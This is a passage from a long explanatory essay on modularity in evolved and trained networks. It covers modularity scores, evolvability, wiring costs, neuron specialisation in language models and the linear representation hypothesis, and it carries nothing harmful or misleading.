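Take six nodes that form two triangles. Each triangle has three internal links and, if the links between the triangles are arranged evenly, half of all the link ends. The score for dividing the network into its two triangles depends on how many links join them:

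| Links between the triangles | Total links | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 × (3/6 − 1/4) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) | 0.36 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 × (3/9 − 1/4) | 0.17 |

A poor division scores lower. If the triangles have one link between them and the two nodes it joins swap groups, each group has only one internal link, and Q is 2 × (1/7 − 1/4) = −0.21. To score a whole network, researchers search for the division with the highest Q.

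The highest possible Q depends on the number of modules. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity*, it is 1 − 1/Z for Z equal modules, which is 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) notes that Q tends to rise with the size of the network, and that random networks can also score high because a search will find some chance clustering. Q therefore means little without a comparison to random networks of the same size. It also describes only connections, so a network could have a high Q even if every module did the same job.

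### Evidence from cells and brains

In 1995, Halder and colleagues activated a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless* in tissue that normally becomes wings, legs or antennae. Eyes grew there, with corneas, pigment and cells that responded electrically to light. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, point out that this changed how the eye related to the rest of the body but not how its parts related to one another.

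Cells contain similar examples. In *Evolution of Modularity*, a blog post based on a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth notes that biologists can make bacteria follow different chemicals by swapping their receptor circuits. Parts of proteins also keep their function when fused to other proteins. The ribosome, which builds proteins, is a counterexample because most of its many pieces have no obvious function of their own.

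Salatiello (2026) reports in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* that analyses of brain connections often find densely linked groups of regions. The review also describes modules in the spinal cord that hold reusable patterns of muscle activity, which makes movement easier for the brain to control. In the experiments on area MT, damage impaired judgements of motion but not of orientation, which is evidence of specialisation.

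However, information passes between a brain's modules more freely than heat passes through the walls of Simon's building. For example, choice signals appeared in well over 100 regions of the mouse brain. Simon noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so physical closeness matters less in brains than in most biological systems.

These examples also concern different properties. Brain maps show which regions are connected, lesions show which functions depend on a region, and the *eyeless* experiment shows which parts of the body a genetic change affects. The properties often go together, but none guarantees the others.

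### Evolvability

Wagner and Altenberg define evolvability as a genome's ability to produce variants that are sometimes improvements. They approach it through attempts to evolve computer programs. In 1959, Friedberg randomly changed programs' code and selected the best results, but this failed because the changes in effect randomised what the programs did. Koza later succeeded by recombining whole branches of programs. Selection can work only if random changes sometimes help, and whether they do depends on how the program is written.

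An organism's modularity depends on how genetic changes affect its body. Many genes affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Wagner and Altenberg call an organism modular if most genes affect only traits that serve the same function. Suppose one mutation in 100 improves an animal's legs. If every mutation also alters the eyes and the heart, with an independent one-in-ten chance of leaving each unharmed, then one mutation in 10,000 improves the legs without harming the eyes or heart. If separate genes control the legs, the rate stays at one in 100.

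Simon illustrates how large such savings can be with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can solve the dials one by one, in about 500 attempts.

It is harder to explain how natural selection would produce this arrangement. Easier adaptation in the future doesn't help an animal survive now. Wagner and Altenberg consider several mechanisms:

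- Selection may push one trait in a new direction while holding the others steady. Mutations that disconnect the changing trait from the rest then have an advantage. In a simulation with 100 genes, this worked but was much slower than the evolution of the trait itself, and continued for about 4,000 generations.
- A gene that makes helpful mutations more likely can spread along with the mutations it makes possible. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, however, and soon separates the two.
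- Genomes gain new genes, and selection is more likely to keep those that improve one function without disturbing others.

They judged in 1996 that too little was known to say which of these was plausible. They also think that animals became modular mostly through the gradual separation of integrated parts, as when similar body segments became specialised. That is the opposite of Hora's method, so even if Simon's argument is correct for molecules, the modularity of animals needs another explanation.

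Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that the benefits attributed to modularity come from a match between the ways an organism can vary and the changes that selection favours, so modules help only when they provide that match. For example, separate genes for the left and right legs would make an animal more modular, but less able to evolve longer legs of equal length.

### Goals that share subproblems

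Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve because new environments often combine familiar subproblems in different ways. An organism that solves each subproblem separately then needs to change less to adapt. They called such changing conditions "modularly varying goals."

One of their tests used small neural networks that received input from an artificial retina, four pixels wide and two high. The networks evolved by random mutation and selection. Certain patterns on each half of the retina counted as objects. Under a fixed goal, a network had to report whether there were objects on both sides. Under varying goals, the task switched repeatedly between this and reporting whether there was an object on at least one side.

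A modular network can switch between these goals with very little change. Suppose one unit outputs +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and another does the same for the right. Their sum is 2, 0 or −2. If the network answers yes when the sum is above 1, it computes "and". Lowering the cut-off to −1 makes it compute "or", and the rest of the network stays the same.

Kashtan and Alon reported that networks evolved under a fixed goal were non-modular, whereas networks evolved under switching goals had a module for each side of the input and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs. In a parallel experiment, logic circuits whose goal switched every 20 generations reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal.

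Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, cite some support from nature: bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But they note that nobody knows how many environments change in this modular way, or whether they change often enough to matter.

The simulation results may be fragile. In 2022, a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to repeat the retina experiment with a simpler method of choosing parents. Their networks were non-modular under both fixed and switching goals, whatever mutation rate or population size they tried. They suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals can favour a non-modular network that happens to handle that switch well, and that a large set of goals, none used twice, might be a better test. Clune and colleagues did obtain modular networks with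 switching goals, so the effect is real in some set-ups, but it seems to depend on details that should not matter under the theory.

### The cost of connections

Clune and colleagues tested another explanation, which the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had raised in 1899. Connections take material to build and energy to maintain, and signals take time to travel along them. Selection for fewer and shorter connections might therefore produce modules as a side effect, even if the environment never changes.

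They used the retina task with the fixed goal of finding objects on both sides. Each network had eight inputs and at most 14 units between the inputs and the output. In one condition, selection favoured performance alone. In the other, it also favoured low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Connection cost counted in only a quarter of selection decisions. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation. The table shows results for the best network from each run.

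| | Performance alone | Performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate units that perfectly answer for each side | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |

Clune and colleagues suggest that selecting for low connection cost also improved performance because it left networks with fewer connections to get right. They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores existed at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favour modular ones. But the networks that performed well at the lowest connection costs were all highly modular.

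The modular networks also adapted faster. When Clune and colleagues moved networks that performed perfectly on the "and" task to the "or" task, those evolved with a penalty on connections needed a median of 3 generations to regain perfect performance, and the others needed 65. In the reverse switch, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Selection for less wiring could therefore create the first modules, and selection for evolvability could then add to them.

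Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Q was still 0.35 when the inputs were in random positions, so the penalty on connection length did not separate the left and right sides merely because each side's inputs had been close together. Modularity also rose when the penalty depended on the number of connections instead of their length. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modular networks.

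Another group later found that a connection cost also led to modular designs for computer chips. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also produced hierarchy, meaning modules within modules, and that hierarchy sped up adaptation even after the researchers controlled for modularity. Clune is also an author of that study, so it isn't an independent replication.

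### Does wiring cost explain modules outside brains?

The case for connection costs is strongest in nervous systems, where several studies suggest that the total length of the wiring is close to the minimum. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks inside cells may have similar costs, though they say these ideas still need testing. For example, only so many regulatory molecules can bind near a gene, and extra steps in a signalling pathway delay the response.

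Wentworth doubts that connection costs are the main cause of modularity across biology. If they were, organisms should spend a large share of their resources on connections, but bacteria need few resources to make their signalling molecules. The human brain may be an exception. Wentworth also thinks the mechanism is too delicate to explain modules in nearly every organism, because a connection cost that is too low has no effect and one that is too high prevents useful connections.

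The point about resources is reasonable but not decisive, because connections could also use few resources because selection has removed most of them. The point about balance may still hold for organisms, even though the simulations gave similar results when cost counted in every selection decision. The algorithm keeps a range of networks with different trade-offs between cost and performance, so it doesn't need a fixed weighting of the two. In an organism, both affect the same number of surviving offspring, so the balance between them may matter more.

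The way mutations change connection strengths may also lead to modularity. Many simulations add a random number to a connection's strength, but Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues argue in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that multiplying by a random number is more realistic. A weak connection then changes only slightly and tends to stay weak. In their simulations, this led to sparse networks, and to modular ones when the task itself was modular, even though the simulations neither penalized connections nor changed the goal.

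These explanations are compatible. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, switching goals at the best rate produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did, and the two together produced more than either alone. Press materials for the paper quote Clune as saying that without a cost, "modules never form", but that was true only when the goal was fixed.

### From biology to interpretability

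Wentworth draws a broader conclusion from this work, which has become an argument for expecting complex systems to be understandable. Its premises are roughly:

1. Environments have modular structure. The demands on an organism fall into groups that vary more or less independently, as the available food can change without any change in the air.
2. Selection builds modules into organisms that match those groups, such as a digestive tract and lungs.
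3. People who know the environment can understand a system with such modules one part at a time.

If evolved systems are modular, their internals can be understood part by part. Wentworth expects the same of trained artificial networks, but this also assumes that gradient descent favours the same structure as natural selection.

The evidence that environments are modular consists mostly of good examples. Breathing and eating do make separate demands, and the bacterial data fit the idea, but nobody has measured how often environments vary in this way. The argument may also be circular, because people may describe the world as separate parts only because they think that way. Simon raised the related possibility that organisms and other complex systems without a hierarchy of parts largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, modular systems are overrepresented among the ones we know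 about.

The simulations support the claim that selection builds modules matching the parts of a task, but only under certain conditions. Although the retina task divides neatly into two halves, a fixed goal without a connection cost produced tangled networks. The ribosome fits this pattern, because the demands on it hardly vary. Connection costs also make an organism's modules weaker evidence about its environment, because they can produce modules that don't correspond to separate problems there. Clune and colleagues tested a task that could not be divided, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on, and a connection cost still raised modularity, though to a lower level.

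Whether modules make a system understandable depends partly on how they interact. In Simon's building, heat flow follows linear equations, so a weak link between two rooms has a small effect. Philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, calls it "a little optimistic" to assume that the same holds elsewhere, because cross-connections in complex systems are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a similar objection from chaos theory, where small differences can grow into large ones. A single connection between two brain areas could decide which of two actions an animal takes, yet it would count as only one link among many in the calculation of Q.

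Researchers also have to find the right parts. Engineers designed the MOS 6502 microprocessor from circuits with distinct functions, but when researchers removed its transistors one at a time, some looked specific to Donkey Kong. Even in the retina simulations, where the researchers knew both subproblems in advance, only 39 percent of the networks that evolved with a connection cost had one unit that gave the answer for the left side and another for the right. In the others, the answer for a side may have been spread over several units, and a researcher would need something like a linear decoder to find it.

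## Do artificial networks become modular when trained?

The retina networks evolved by mutation and selection, but most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinary training lacks two proposed causes of biological modularity, because the goal doesn't alternate and connections have no length. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out that if two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, neither the error nor the usual penalties on weights change. In a brain, the same swap would make some connections longer.

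Other causes of modularity have rough counterparts in artificial networks. Many researchers penalise large weights, which resembles a connection cost that ignores distance, and some prune networks by deleting the smallest weights. Training data are varied, and a language model in effect learns many tasks at once. To find out whether these pressures are enough to produce modularity, we have to examine connections and functions separately, because a network can have specialised units without dividing into densely connected groups.

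### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked only at connections. They treated each unit as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link, then used an algorithm to divide the network into 12 groups. Their score is

n-cut = sum over groups of (link strength leaving the group) / (total link strength at the group's nodes)

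A network with a low n-cut is clusterable, meaning it divides easily into groups. When one link joins the two triangles from the earlier example, each triangle has seven link ends, one of which belongs to the joining link. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. With three links between the triangles, the n-cut rises to 3/9 + 3/9 = 0.67. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of link strength that crosses from one group to another.

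Any uneven set of weights will form clusters to some extent. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with untrained ones and with 50 copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the weights but destroys their arrangement. The table shows average results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Before training, such networks had an n-cut of 10.2 to 10.4.

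| Training | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| With pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| With pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| With pruning and a penalty on absolute weights | 10.06 | 2.72 |

Dropout means switching off random units during training. In the first three conditions, every network was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies, so training arranges the weights into groups. But the groups are weak, since about 74 percent of the link strength in the pruned networks crossed between groups, compared with 77 percent after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

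In the last row, a penalty on absolute weights made the networks much less clusterable than their shuffled copies. This is surprising because such a penalty is the closest thing in ordinary training to a connection cost. One possible explanation is that so few large weights remain that shuffling them splits the network into separate pieces, while a working network has to stay connected. The retina task also divided neatly into two halves, unlike digit recognition.

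Filan and colleagues trained networks on a divisible task, in which each image showed two digits side by side and the network had to report the last digit of their sum. Pruned networks beat their shuffled copies by 0.72 on this task, but by only 0.11 when both digits were the same and the network had to report that digit. With pictures of clothing, the divisible task also gave a larger margin over shuffling, but its raw n-cut was slightly worse. Mixing two unrelated kinds of image in one dataset gave n-cuts between those for each kind alone, so varied data are not enough to produce clusters.

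Results for convolutional networks were weaker. Small ones were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, compared with 4.19 for its shuffled copies, so its low n-cut comes mostly from the way its designers connected the layers.

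Clustering seems to depend on learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels became more clusterable than shuffled copies only when the researchers used few enough images for the networks to memorise the labels. But learning a task doesn't require strong clusters. When the researchers strengthened the weights within arbitrary groups before training, pruned networks ended up more clustered, with an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, but equally accurate. Clune and colleagues had also found that networks could perform perfectly at any level of modularity.

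### From clusters to functions

A cluster of connections need not have a distinct function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters in image networks have distinct functions. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. For unusually many clusters, switching off the cluster reduced accuracy more than switching off the random groups did. But the typical cluster was often no more important to accuracy than a random group.

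The clusters weren't specialised for particular categories of object. By one measure, damaging a cluster affected the categories more evenly than damaging a random group of units. There was better evidence that the units in a cluster respond to related visual features, because a single artificial image could often excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group. The effect was largest for clusters formed by grouping units with correlated activity, which is to be expected because such units tend to respond to the same images. In VGG-16, a large ImageNet network, clusters based only on weights were also excited more strongly than random groups, but the difference was about 9 to 16 percent.

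### Many tasks in one network

Specialisation is easier to find when a network learns several distinct tasks. In 2019, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* uses the same design, which has 256 recurrent units. Two rings of 32 input units represent stimuli, and a ring of 32 output units represents the response. One more input signals when the network should hold its gaze, and one more output indicates whether it is doing so. The design does not assign recurrent units to tasks, but after training, some groups of units were active during only one task.

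Dobs and colleagues (2022) asked why the human brain has separate areas for faces and objects. *A tale of two lexica* describes how they first trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects. Each network did better than the other on the task it was trained on, so the features that are good for recognising faces are not the best for recognising objects. They also trained a single network on both tasks, and it separated into one part specialised for faces and another for objects.

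Salatiello suggests that these results may have the same cause as Kashtan and Alon's, since the networks faced several goals with shared parts. But Kashtan and Alon switched the goal, whereas these networks had to remain good at every task. Sharing units is also useful when tasks overlap. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* notes that networks trained on multiple tasks reuse representations and computations across them. A network can have some units that serve one task and others that serve many.

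### Specialised neurons in language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

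Each test item came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance as

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two versions and the answer depends on it. For example, activations of 3 and 1 with a gradient of 0.5 give a score of 1.

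Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9 percent within a domain and 3.0 percent between domains, so even tasks in the same domain relied mostly on different top neurons. They then overwrote one task's top neurons with their activations from the alternative version and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks.

| Domain of the overwritten neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
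|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results. The neurons also seem to do more than respond to the vocabulary of each domain, such as words about people or objects. GPT-2 can use these words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks, and it showed only the broad division between language and everything else. Further controls for similar wording supported this conclusion.

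Han and colleagues call this organisation modular, but they measured specialisation, not whether the neurons form densely connected groups. Neurons for different domains were mostly in the same layers. Han and colleagues also assigned tasks to domains based on human brain research, though many of these particular tasks have never been tested in a scanner.

A brain would save energy by using separate neurons for separate tasks. Training doesn't penalise a language model for activating more neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest that it arises because tasks that share neurons interfere with each other. If arithmetic and social reasoning shared neurons, the two would be hard to do at once, and learning to do one better could damage the other. Their experiments did not test this explanation. The models also learned from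 text written by people, so they are not a fully independent comparison with brains.

In a second study, *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for different divisions in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They called a neuron selective if its average activity in one domain was more than 60 percent of the sum of its averages in all four domains tested. With English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code as the domains, 0.65 to 1.14 percent of neurons were selective. With four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, none of the 939,008 neurons were.

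Interventions had similar results. In the largest model, switching off the 2 percent of neurons most selective for Chinese raised its prediction error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats more than switching off random neurons did, so the probability it gave to the correct next piece of text fell by a factor of about 5,000. Its predictions for English barely changed. Switching off the neurons most selective for a subject reduced accuracy on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, so there was only a little specialisation by subject.

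Armstrong and colleagues propose that models develop separate neurons only where the training data already divide into separate sets of words and symbols. This resembles the idea that organisms become modular because their environments are modular. But the researchers compared existing models without changing the training data, so the explanation remains untested. The separation is also incomplete, since switching off code neurons cut accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points.

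The two studies are compatible. A neuron might have the same average activity in every domain, but respond differently to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 and affect only the answers to arithmetic problems. It would count as specialised by Han and colleagues' measure but not by Armstrong and colleagues'. The kind of reasoning needed also differs less between academic subjects than between arithmetic and social judgement.

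The number of modules may depend on the method too. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter model into modules and labelled them with skills such as programming, mathematics and writing. When it used 10 modules, one large module covered programming. When it used 20, that module split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code.

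### Modules by design

Mixture-of-experts language models don't leave the division to training. Part of each layer consists of separate sub-networks, called experts. For each piece of text, a small routing function chooses a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = α₁m₁(x) + α₂m₂(x) + …

where x is the input, each m is a chosen expert and each α is its weight. If the router picks two of eight equal experts, the model uses only a quarter of its expert weights at that step. Developers adopted the design mainly for this saving, according to Han and colleagues.

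The design keeps the experts' internal connections separate, but it doesn't determine what each expert does. Two experts could learn the same function, or one skill could be spread over all of them. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues used extra training to encourage experts to specialise as brain networks do. The resulting models reasoned as well as before and were easier to interpret and steer. This training would be less necessary if experts reliably specialised that way without it.

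### Adding a wiring cost

Liu and colleagues added the biological pressure that ordinary training lacks. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and minimises

prediction error + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

Here w is a connection's weight and d its length, b is a unit's constant term, y is the distance between layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty if the units are 0.1 apart, but 1 if they are 2 apart. If all lengths are equal, this becomes the ordinary penalty on absolute weights. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections that it cannot shorten gradually, so the method also occasionally swaps units within a layer when this reduces the penalty.

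In one test, a network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network was trained to compute the distance between two points. One of its layers ended up with a single active unit, which carried the squared distance. Gradient descent can therefore produce modules that match the parts of a task when training penalizes connections, as evolution did in the retina simulations.

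Visible modules don't always work independently. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three branches, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. If the branches were reliable voters, the remaining two would still produce the right answer, so the branches depend on one another more than the comparison suggests. Changes to the starting weights with a standard deviation of only one millionth also led to a different arrangement in the later layers.

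With the penalty, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, and the error on the distance formula rose about tenfold but remained small. The main limitation is the small scale of the experiments, which all ran on a laptop-class processor within two hours. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for large language models.

### When separate neurons save energy

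A penalty on activity can also affect which neurons carry which variables. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when giving each variable its own neurons minimises the penalty and when mixing variables does. They call the first kind of code modular, though it is a form of specialisation and does not imply that the connections form groups.

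In their model, each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. Rates cannot be negative, and a linear decoder must recover every variable exactly. The best code that meets these conditions minimizes the sum of the average squared firing rate and a penalty on squared weights.

Take two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, that each average zero. A mixed neuron has the rate w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The alternative is two neurons with rates w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. When we square these rates and average them, the terms for the variables are the same in both cases, and only the constants differ. Mixing is cheaper if

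b² < b₁² + b₂²

Each constant has to be just large enough to keep the rate from going below zero. If both weights are positive and both variables can reach their lowest values at the same time, b must equal b₁ + b₂, and its square is larger than b₁² + b₂², which favors separate neurons. If the two lowest values never occur together, b can be smaller, which may favor mixing.

We can check this with a complete code for two small datasets. In the first, (s₁, s₂) is equally often (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), the corners of a square. In the second, it is equally often (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), the corners of a diamond. The separate code has rates s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. The mixed code has rates

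z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b

where b is √2 for the square and 1/√2 for the diamond. Both codes have the same sum of squared weights, so we need to compare only their activity.

| Data | Variance of the variables | Squared constants, separate | Squared constants, mixed | Total, separate | Total, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

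The square favours separate neurons and the diamond favours mixing, even though the variables are uncorrelated in both.

For correlated variables, the comparison also includes their covariance c. Measure each variable from its average, choosing its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two lowest values, and m the lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ anywhere in the data. The best code keeps the variables separate if, for every pair of non-zero weights,

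m² + 2w₁w₂c > (w₁m₁)² + (w₂m₂)²

Whether the best code is separate or mixed depends mainly on the extremes of the data. If every combination of extreme values occurs, it is best to encode each variable in separate neurons, even if the variables are strongly correlated. In one simulation, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect decoding. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare combinations no longer affected the code.

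The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, different units represented the two variables. Removing extreme combinations made the units mix the variables, whereas removing combinations along the diagonal didn't. Without the penalties and the constraint against negative activity, the network did not separate the variables at all.

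Many ordinary networks have units whose activity cannot go below zero, and many are trained with a penalty on squared weights, but few penalise activity directly. In this theory, the penalty on activity determines which of the two codes a network uses, so the theory doesn't readily explain the specialised neurons in language models.

The theory also gives a reason to be careful about calling neurons mixed, because a neuron that appears mixed may encode a single variable that the analysis left out. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded the position of only one. When the researchers included only two of the objects' positions in their analysis, neurons for the third appeared to mix those two.

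### Modularity without decodability, and the reverse

In the mixed code for the diamond, neither variable has its own neuron, but a linear decoder recovers both exactly; for example, s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 − 1. The same kind of mixing can change the modularity of a network's connections without affecting what a linear decoder can recover.

Suppose two inputs, a and b, are each +1 or −1, and two units compute u = a + b and v = a − b. Both inputs connect equally strongly to both units, so no division of these four nodes has a modularity Q above 0. A linear decoder can still recover a as (u + v)/2 and b as (u − v)/2. It can't decode whether a and b match, because that is an XOR distinction and u and v are only weighted sums of a and b.

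Adding a second block of the same kind, with its own two inputs and no links to the first, raises Q to 0.5, the maximum for two modules, but doesn't change the first block's activity. If we then keep the same connections but make v the absolute value of a − b, a linear decoder can now tell whether the inputs match, because v is 0 if they do and 2 if they don't. But it can no longer always recover a, because (u, v) is (0, 2) both when a is 1 and b is −1 and when a is −1 and b is 1.

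| Network | Highest Q | Is a exactly decodable? | Is a match exactly decodable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0 | Yes | No |
| Two separate blocks | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Two separate blocks, with the absolute value | 0.5 | No | Yes |

Liu and colleagues may have found a real example of a tangled code in a network with few connections. They trained a small transformer to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new input. Earlier work had found that transformers represent the slope linearly. After training with a wiring penalty, no single unit determined the slope, and pairs of units encoded it nonlinearly. A linear probe of the whole layer might still have recovered it.

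In Armstrong and colleagues' study of academic subjects, by contrast, a linear probe could identify a question's subject with more than 85 percent accuracy, though no neuron was selective for any subject. Such a probe could recognise biomedical questions, but switching off the neurons most active for them to remove a model's knowledge of biomedicine would also damage its answers on other subjects.

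## Do artificial networks represent features as directions?

Armstrong and colleagues' probe identified a question's subject using directions in activation space that involve many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks generally store features this way. If so, a researcher who finds a feature's direction can measure the feature with a weighted sum of neuron activations and change it by adding a multiple of that direction, without understanding any single neuron.

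Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The idea is older than these papers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the lists of numbers a language network had learned for words, called word vectors, could be used for rough arithmetic, with "king" minus "queen" close to "man" minus "woman". This works better for some words than others, and one set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one.

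### Strong, weak and causal forms

The usual definition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If features 1, 2 and so on have strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and each has its own direction W, then the activation pattern is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions is an encoding model of the network's own activity. The features can be complicated functions of the input, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so the network as a whole can still compute a nonlinear function.

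Lee and colleagues distinguish three forms of the hypothesis, which differ in what would falsify them.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction. One feature that the network uses but represents in some other way would refute it.

The weak form of the hypothesis is that some features are directions. One good example is enough to prove it, and no counterexample can refute it, because it doesn't claim that every feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis, although most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on this form.

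The causal form, due to Park and colleagues, concerns pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Under this form, the differences between paired inputs share a subspace (ideally a single direction), a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding the direction to the activations changes the concept in the output. For a particular concept, the differences may instead point in unrelated directions, the probe may fail on new pairs, or adding the direction may leave the output unchanged. This form is hard to apply to the many features that have no natural opposite. For example, it is unclear what the counterpart of a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge would be.

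To make the claims testable, Lee and colleagues propose that researchers always specify the model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerated error. They should also say whether they mean that a linear decoder can recover the feature or that the network uses it. In the monkey experiments, decoding tested the first kind of claim, and silencing and stimulation tested the second. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

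### Why directions might arise

The simplest reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is that every layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input. If a feature lies along a direction, any unit in the next layer can extract it in one step, and different units can respond to different combinations of features. A network could store a feature nonlinearly and use several layers to recover it, but Elhage and colleagues expect this to be inefficient. This reason applies only partly to brains, because nonlinear dendrites may let a neuron extract in one step what an artificial unit could not.

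Another reason applies only to the end of a language model. To choose the next word, the model gives each word in its vocabulary a score h·u, where h is the last layer's activation pattern and u is a list of weights for that word. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. The total cancels when we compare two words:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·u(queen) − h·u(king) = h·[u(queen) − u(king)]

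The probability the model gives "queen" relative to "king" depends only on how far h lies along one direction. Park and colleagues built their theory on this, and Jiang and colleagues proved that training with softmax favours linear structure.

Both proofs cover only the last layer. Yet Lee and colleagues report that probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle layers, and that researchers have found nonlinear codes most often in the last one. The proofs therefore don't explain most of the evidence. They also don't clearly apply to brains, which don't finish by scoring a fixed list of words.

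Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to cover the other layers by starting from the architecture. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the parts that move information between words read that total through a matrix of weights. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature decoded through such a linear interface must lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context. Their proof is that if part of the network computes w·h from the residual stream h, nothing in h at right angles to w can affect the result, so the feature must lie along w.

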